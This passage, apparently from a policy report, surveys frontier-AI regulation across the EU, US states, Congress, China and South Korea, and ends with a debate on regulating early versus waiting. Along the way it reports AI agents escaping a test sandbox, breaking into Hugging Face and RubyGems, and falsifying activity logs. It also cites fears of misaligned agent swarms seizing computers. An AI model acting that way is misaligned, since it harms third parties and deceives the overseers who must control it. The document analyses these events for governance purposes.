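The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes them from the recipients' side. He writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then, but that the AI Office now assumed developers had used the year to prepare their documents, check whether their models posed systemic risk, and either sign the code or find another way to comply.

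The European Commission sent AI developers two sets of questions. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Many of the requests concerned copyright. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

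Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain their safety measures. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. She did not name the companies that received requests, but said some others had received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine.

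#### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The July break-in at Hugging Face came less than three weeks before the powers took effect. Foo (2026) reports that officials said at a briefing that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their models' intrusions before making them public. OpenAI announced its agents' part in the break-in a day after discovering it, so the Commission heard of it within the code's five-day limit.

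OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, in May at the software repository RubyGems, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). RubyGems had to suspend new registrations for four days and remove more than 500 malicious files. The AI Office learned the details after independent security researchers published them in September. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

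OpenAI also did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* infers from these unreported incidents that the company may read the term "serious incident" narrowly. The Act could be read that way. The Commission had warned developers earlier in September to take incident reporting seriously, but it has not announced any penalty over RubyGems.

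In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information about the intrusions. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). Among other things, the Commission asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation. A request for information does not mean the Commission has found a breach of the law.

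The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question matters beyond these incidents because the code relies on developers noticing what their models do.

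#### Reports from outside the companies

The AI Office has also opened several channels for reporting breaches. Anyone can use its complaint tool to report a provider whose AI systems the Office supervises. Firms that build on another company's model have their own channel, which the software company in the hiring example could use to report a developer that refused to supply information the company is entitled to. People who work with AI developers can report confidentially through a whistleblower tool, and since August 2026 EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act.

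The RubyGems case suggests why such channels are useful. A regulator can request documents only about an incident it has heard of, and in this case it depended on researchers with no connection to the company to learn of it.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has any power over the events it is asking about. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market, which would exempt the unreleased model that carried out most of the July break-in. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale, so applying it to unreleased models is a complex question of interpretation. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in Lawfare that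 the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but future ones may not be.

The Commission says the duties on systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run until the developer retires it. The AI Act's text partly supports this view. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. A recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, though recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties by themselves.

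The exclusion in Article 2 does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This exception fits the case poorly because OpenAI meant its tests to stay inside a sandbox, even though the agents entered another company's servers. No court has yet ruled on any of these points.

Even if the Commission is right, its most drastic power, withdrawing a model from the market, does little here because nobody can buy the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, adds in Soares's article that a company can say it has shut down one model and moved to another. He would rather have regulators specify which safeguards they can demand, such as cutting a model's access to the internet until its developer has fixed the problem. Article 93 appears to allow such an order if an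 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, so the AI Office would have to carry out its first evaluation before giving one.

### Can the AI Office check what developers tell it?

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Virkkunen said in June that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. METR has six people inside Anthropic alone. If the AI Office gave every developer as much attention, its evaluation unit could cover only six of them, with no staff left to read replies from the other companies it has written to. Pour Demain, a policy group that favours strict enforcement, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

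The Commission has several sources of outside help. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports its staff, and the Commission has invited bids for technical assistance that includes testing AI agents. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the AI Office on model testing. The Scientific Panel brings in experts whom the Commission could hardly hire at public-sector salaries, but the field is small, so these experts may have ties to AI companies. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which OpenAI has since admitted as one of its embedded assessors. Members must declare such interests.

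The upper tier depends at almost every step on developers' own statements, and more staff would matter most for checking them. A developer reports how much computing it used, runs most of the tests, chooses what level of risk it will accept and judges whether an incident was serious. In November two members of the European Parliament, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several civil society groups, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter about this. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about compute and test results, and the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Uuk, whose newsletter describes the letter, works for the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for strict rules.

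The AI Office already has the legal power to demand the records of a developer's chips and to repeat a test on the model itself. The level of risk a developer considers acceptable is harder to challenge, because the code sets no fixed standard to compare it with.

Whether the Commission has been slow is debatable. It sent its first requests within a month of gaining the power to do so. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened proceedings against X within months but took another two years to impose its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce its safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the powers are sufficient but thinks the AI Office needs more money, expertise and political support to use them.

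Central enforcement is one advantage these rules have over the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce with very unequal resources. A developer of a general-purpose model deals with one regulator and cannot benefit from choosing a lenient country.

### The industry's objections

Many companies think the rules are unclear or too demanding. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. That month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone important parts of the Act for two years.

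The complaint about clarity has some basis. Terms such as "state of the art" and "adequate" change meaning as methods improve, and a company can face a very large fine for misjudging them. The dispute over RubyGems depended on a similar term. But vague wording can also help a company, because it can argue afterwards that it had no duty to act.

How much work the duties add depends on what a developer would have done anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic already test for dangerous abilities, publish safety frameworks and give outside evaluators access, so for them the Act mostly adds paperwork and the risk of a penalty. For a company that has just passed 10²⁵ operations in training a model and has no safety team, nearly all the required work is new. The code allows smaller companies to use simpler procedures, but a small company with a very capable model may pose as much risk as a large one.

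The Commission refused to delay the duties for general-purpose models, although it later supported more time for the rules on high-risk uses. It uses the code, the guidelines and the compliance dialogues to address the complaint about uncertainty. In the dialogues, a developer can ask what the AI Office expects before anyone considers a fine.

MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading developers, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have pressed for industry-led safety standards since the hacking incidents. Engineers at these companies know the technology best and could revise a standard faster than lawmakers can amend a statute, but they would also be setting requirements for their own employers. The Act already provides for such standards. If a European standards body adopts one at the Commission's request and the Commission then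 recognises it, developers that follow it gain a legal presumption of compliance, which signing the code does not provide.

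## What do American and Asian laws require?

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so its rules for frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. All three laws rely mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish how they manage the most serious risks and follow what they publish.

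### California's SB 53

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, defines two groups of companies. A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The law deals only with *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

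- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

SB 53 therefore doesn't cover voice-cloning fraud, biased hiring software or harmful companion apps, though other California laws may apply to them. The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

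A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it defines dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its models' weights and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. With each new frontier model, the company publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. Smaller frontier developers publish a much simpler report, with details such as the release date, intended uses and a way to contact the company.

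Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain incident reports or these summaries through the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

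All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

#### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for warning the authorities, or a responsible colleague, about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for warnings and monthly updates on the company's response. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

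Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. One amendment removed contractors. California's general labour law still protects employees whom SB 53 leaves out if they report a violation of the law, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law. For example, SB 53 does not protect a programmer outside the safety team who thinks a lawful release could cause a disaster.

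A large developer that fails to publish a required document or file an incident report, makes a misleading statement, or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million. For the smallest company in this group, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with an EU maximum of at least 3%. The penalty provision doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so they have duties but face no fine under the law.

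### What the law leaves to the company

SB 53 specifies which topics a company's framework must address, but not how the company must handle them. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

Suppose the developer of the coding model from the earlier example finds that 15 of 50 beginners can break into a practice network with the model's help. If its framework requires extra safeguards once a quarter of beginners succeed, the company must add them, but if the threshold is half, it can release the model as it is. It could apparently also raise the threshold after seeing the result, if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It would break the law by ignoring its own threshold or publishing a false summary of the test.

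*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offers a serious defence of this freedom. It argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that specified a test in 2025 might now require developers to run an obsolete one. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies and see which have written lax ones. But publication restrains a company only if customers, investors or officials read its framework and act on it.

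### How SB 53 has worked so far

SB 53 lists a cyberattack by a model without human oversight as one of three routes to catastrophe. An attack of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the law did not require a report. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion.

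The incident came closest to the reporting category for models that deceive their developer, because some of the agents had falsified their activity logs. The category excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Even so, deception must be reported only if it materially increases catastrophic risk, and it is easy to argue that this deception did not.

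Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and the means to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom's office replied that the state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change, and a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable. OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

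The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February it claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without special safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed this (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). In September the group said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Both complaints depend on commitments that OpenAI wrote itself, and before 2026 no law like SB 53 would have penalized the company for breaking them. But the Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, and the state has announced no penalty. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was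 "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

#### A lawsuit under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

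The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. A public nuisance is something that endangers a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river. The state argues that OpenAI endangered anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also argues that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and its monitoring as robust.

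The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

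If the suit succeeds, it could achieve more than SB 53 can, because SB 53's remedy is a fine, not an order to change how a company tests its models. It would also show that disclosure has an indirect effect, since a prosecutor can compare a company's public description of its safeguards with what happened.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble SB 53 more closely. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk has summarized the two laws' similarities and remaining differences.

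| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The same, if the company develops, deploys or operates the model in New York |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same |
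| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who manage the risk of safety incidents | No provision |
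| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York also gives the job to a more powerful regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports and charge large developers for the cost of the scheme. Each of these developers must give the office a statement naming its owners and renew it every two years. A company that fails to file or pay faces a fine of $1,000 a day.

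The office can also write binding regulations (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it may be able to fill in details that California's law leaves to companies, without waiting for the legislature. It cannot use this power to restore everything that lawmakers removed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts had outside audits, whistleblower protection and higher fines than the final version. New York's general labour law still protects workers who report a substantial danger to public safety. Nobody can have broken the RAISE Act yet, so there is no enforcement to assess.

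Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised in its framework, but may not be able to object that the company promised too little. The audits and the duty to have a framework begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law's disclosure statements and whistleblower protection (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

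### The dispute over state laws

*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law. Companies that want it object to a patchwork of state laws. They argue that a developer sells the same model in every state, so fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would cost it money without making the model any safer. Start-ups would suffer most, they say, because they have the fewest lawyers. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no safety rules of its own. They warn that if it replaced state laws with weak rules or none, the public would lose its only protection and the states could not restore it.

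The patchwork of state laws on frontier models is still small. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor would meet most of the requirements that differ between the three laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the EU's data protection law. The complaint about a patchwork applies more strongly to the hundreds of other state bills on chatbots, hiring software and deepfakes, which follow no common model. It therefore matters a great deal whether a federal law would displace only state rules on frontier safety or state AI laws in general.

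#### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which targets what it calls "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it objected to. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a federal statute that would preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

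An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and both of the obvious constitutional arguments are uncertain. One is that the law places an excessive burden on trade between states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs for pork sold in California. The other is that the law forces companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of content. SB 53 also requires companies to describe their policies, but courts may be more willing to accept this requirement because the policies concern physical dangers.

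The order has not stopped states from enacting AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted its law the following July. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge New York's law. In August, KPMG (2026) still described challenges to the three states' laws as possible. The California and New York laws also let each state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least about as strict. Davis Polk notes that no such federal rule exists yet.

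### What Congress has considered

Congress has so far refused to displace state laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A June 2026 draft would have preempted state laws for three years.

In July 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would require companies that build the most powerful AI systems to disclose the dangers, let independent reviewers assess the systems' safety and report dangerous incidents to the government, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the two representatives' draft would turn the states' shared template into a single federal framework and preempt other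 state law. Trahan proposed revisions on 19 November.

The independent reviews make the bill closer to Illinois's law than to California's. Supporters can argue that it would extend protection to people in all fifty states, but states might lose the power to go further, as California now does. On 16 September, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other House members from both parties asked House leaders to act urgently on AI legislation, calling the recent incidents "warning shots".

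Senators have discussed stronger measures, including a *duty of care* and a power to block releases. A duty of care obliges a company to take reasonable precautions, whatever its own framework says. This closes the main gap in a disclosure law, because a developer could be in breach even if it followed its own lax framework exactly. However, a company may not learn what a court considers reasonable until after an accident. Officials could use a power to block releases before any harm occurs, but they would have to judge a model quickly and might delay a useful one by mistake.

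Anthropic wrote its own bill, which Politico published in October. It would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

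The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Critics object that the list of traits is too broad. Reason said in the title of its November article that the bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI".

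| Proposal | What triggers it | Duty | Government power | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Building the most powerful AI systems | Disclose risks, undergo independent reviews, report dangerous incidents | Receives incident reports | Replaces the states' frontier rules with one federal framework |
| Senate talks | No agreed text | Take reasonable care | Could block releases | No agreed text |
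| Anthropic's draft | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Outside evaluation | Could block a model after proving imminent catastrophic risk in court | Overrides some state laws, in wording Anthropic plans to change |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI or listed "precursor" traits | Do not build such systems, and pause advanced development | A new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence | No preemption reported |

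None of these proposals had become law by 5 December 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was still an outline. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Despite the dispute over who should regulate, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the government may do when a framework is poor or a model is dangerous.

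### China

China's rules apply mainly to services for the public, regardless of how much computing power a developer used to train the model. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for people in mainland China. They exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public. An accident during a laboratory test, like the one at OpenAI, would therefore fall outside these measures, though China's cybersecurity laws might still apply.

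A provider must use lawful sources of training data, protect personal information, and remove and report illegal content. If its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most popular chatbots could, it must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this works much like a licence, because the company must satisfy the regulator before launching the service.

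The assessment uses fixed numerical limits, which SB 53 does not. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 bars developers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. It also requires them to keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

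An inspector can repeat this test and get a clear result. But the test measures political obedience as well as safety, because models must also avoid content that undermines state power or "core socialist values". It is also a poor measure of whether a model can help a beginner hack a company. China's separate AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, addresses such dangers, including weapons and loss of control, but companies do not have to follow it.

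China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear when AI-generated content might confuse the public. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The rules also cover platforms, where most labels get lost. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. If there is no hidden label, but a user declares the content AI-generated or the platform detects signs that it is, the platform must mark it as possibly or probably generated. Users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but they then become responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

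China has no single AI law. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time, but mainly commits the state to supporting research and improving safety oversight. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as Ifeng reported that month in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could apply to models before their release, which the 2023 measures do not. This is still a plan, and the existing measures remain in force.

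### South Korea

South Korea has put most of its AI rules in one statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act supports the industry and imposes three sets of duties.

In South Korea, companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI, and must label what the AI produces. Realistic fakes need a label that people will easily notice. Companies that offer *high-impact* AI, in fields such as health care, hiring, lending and energy, must manage its risks, explain its results as far as is technically possible, and keep a person in charge. The supplier of the hiring software in the earlier example would probably have these duties in South Korea, as it would in the EU.

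In South Korea, developers of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, as in California, and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how widely it could affect people. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a representative there.

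The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The ministry can fine a company for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative or ignoring an order. If a company neglects its duty to assess a powerful system's risks, the ministry can fine it only after it disobeys an order to comply. For a large developer, the order and the bad publicity are likely to matter more than the fine.

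The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adapt. The earliest fines could therefore come in late January 2027, a few weeks after New York's law takes effect.

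## Should governments act early or wait for evidence?

Lawmakers wrote most of the rules for frontier models to prevent disasters that have not happened, so they had to guess what those disasters would look like. If they had waited for one to happen, the rules would have come too late for its victims.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, firms and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Hardly anyone then could have predicted smog or car-dependent suburbs.

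The evidence dilemma resembles this *Collingridge dilemma*, but Bengio and colleagues add that governments can entrench ineffective measures by acting too early. Rules become hard to remove for much the same reasons technologies do. Companies hire staff to comply with them, consultants sell advice on them, and an agency's budget may depend on them.

Collingridge described an early stage, when a technology's effects are hard to predict, and a later one, when the technology is hard to change because it is widely used. General-purpose AI leaves little time between the two, because people have adopted it faster than they adopted the personal computer. However, a developer can change a model on its own servers overnight, whereas carmakers could not change the cars they had already sold. Developers also cannot change copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

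### The case for acting early

Supporters of early action often appeal to the *precautionary principle*. In the version governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This lets a government act without proof but doesn't settle how much it should spend. A stricter version requires developers to prove a product is safe before they sell it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strict version, applied consistently, forbids every choice, because doing nothing also carries risks. For example, blocking an AI model that might help a terrorist could delay a drug that the model would have helped to find.

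The weaker version is most persuasive when the harm is irreversible. A company that discovers bias in its hiring software can correct it and compensate the people it rejected, but nobody can undo an epidemic or take back model weights that others have downloaded. A government that regulates too early can repeal the rule and accept some waste, whereas regulating after an irreversible harm has occurred comes too late to help.

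Waiting for evidence is riskier when AI advances quickly. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the entire internet with a *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is an executive's judgement about his own industry, and no experiment has tested it.

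Legislatures move far more slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. If a government waits for complete evidence before drafting a law, companies may not have to obey that law until years later.

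Calls for more evidence can also be a tactic to delay regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which talk of "evidence-based policy" helped delay regulation and protect both industries.

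Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and they set out 15 goals that would help. Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do substantially more toward these goals. The argument suits AI well because developers hold most of the relevant information. If no law requires them to report incidents, a lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred.

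### The case for waiting

Lawmakers may regulate a technical design that developers are about to leave behind. *A Moving Target*, which Leicht wrote just after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state laws in July 2025, shows this in the history of the AI Act. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models at the last minute, including a compute threshold and duties before release. Developers then began to make models more capable by giving them more time to reason, and to release them in frequent updates, so the code of practice had to adjust the rules again. Leicht thinks SB 1047 would have had similar trouble. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses most of the Claude models released in 2026, which supports his view.

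Leicht also doubts that anyone can reliably predict the next design. Owners can use the same cluster of chips for almost any kind of AI, so regulators can infer little about what they will build from its size and ownership. Researchers publish some breakthroughs years before they matter, but the public learns of others only when a company sells a product based on them. He therefore cannot say whether a comprehensive law should cover models, systems or companies, or whether it should rely on duties before harm occurs or penalties afterwards.

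In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason for restraint. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They want governments to use that time to build *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source.

They oppose policies that restrict powerful models to a few approved companies, arguing that this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same weaknesses if one of those companies made a mistake. But like Casper and colleagues, they support early measures that reduce uncertainty, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

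Delaying medical research also harms people, though nobody can name them in advance. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If strict rules slow medical research by a year, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived, and reporters won't connect their deaths with the rules.

A government can also slow development too early, before anyone knows how to use the extra time. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now favours a slower pace because he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

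### How each side replies

Supporters of early action can accept much of what Leicht says. Duties to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and admit outside evaluators don't depend on how developers build their models, and Leicht considers them a clear improvement. He also opposed the moratorium. He concedes much of the case against waiting, since a single technical advance could raise AI's abilities so suddenly that governments would learn of it too late from data on jobs or growth. He objects to comprehensive regulation, but he also thinks transparency alone falls well short of what the danger may require.

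Resilience takes years to build, and many organisations are still slow to patch known software flaws. Slow adoption also does not protect against accidents during development, such as the July break-in.

Those who favor waiting have a good answer to the tobacco example. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so by 1965 the American government had strong evidence and was slow to use it. The example is therefore a stronger argument against ignoring proof than for acting without it. People also remember tobacco and fossil fuels because the dangers were real, so a fair test would include cases in which an industry asked for more evidence and turned out to be right.

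Those who favor waiting can also argue that early rules are harder to reverse than their supporters suggest. If a strict law causes a laboratory to move abroad, or investors not to fund one, repealing the law may not undo the loss. Legislatures also have limited time, and they seldom prioritize fixing a law that does modest damage every year.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows which of these disagreements matter most. All the numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units of loss.

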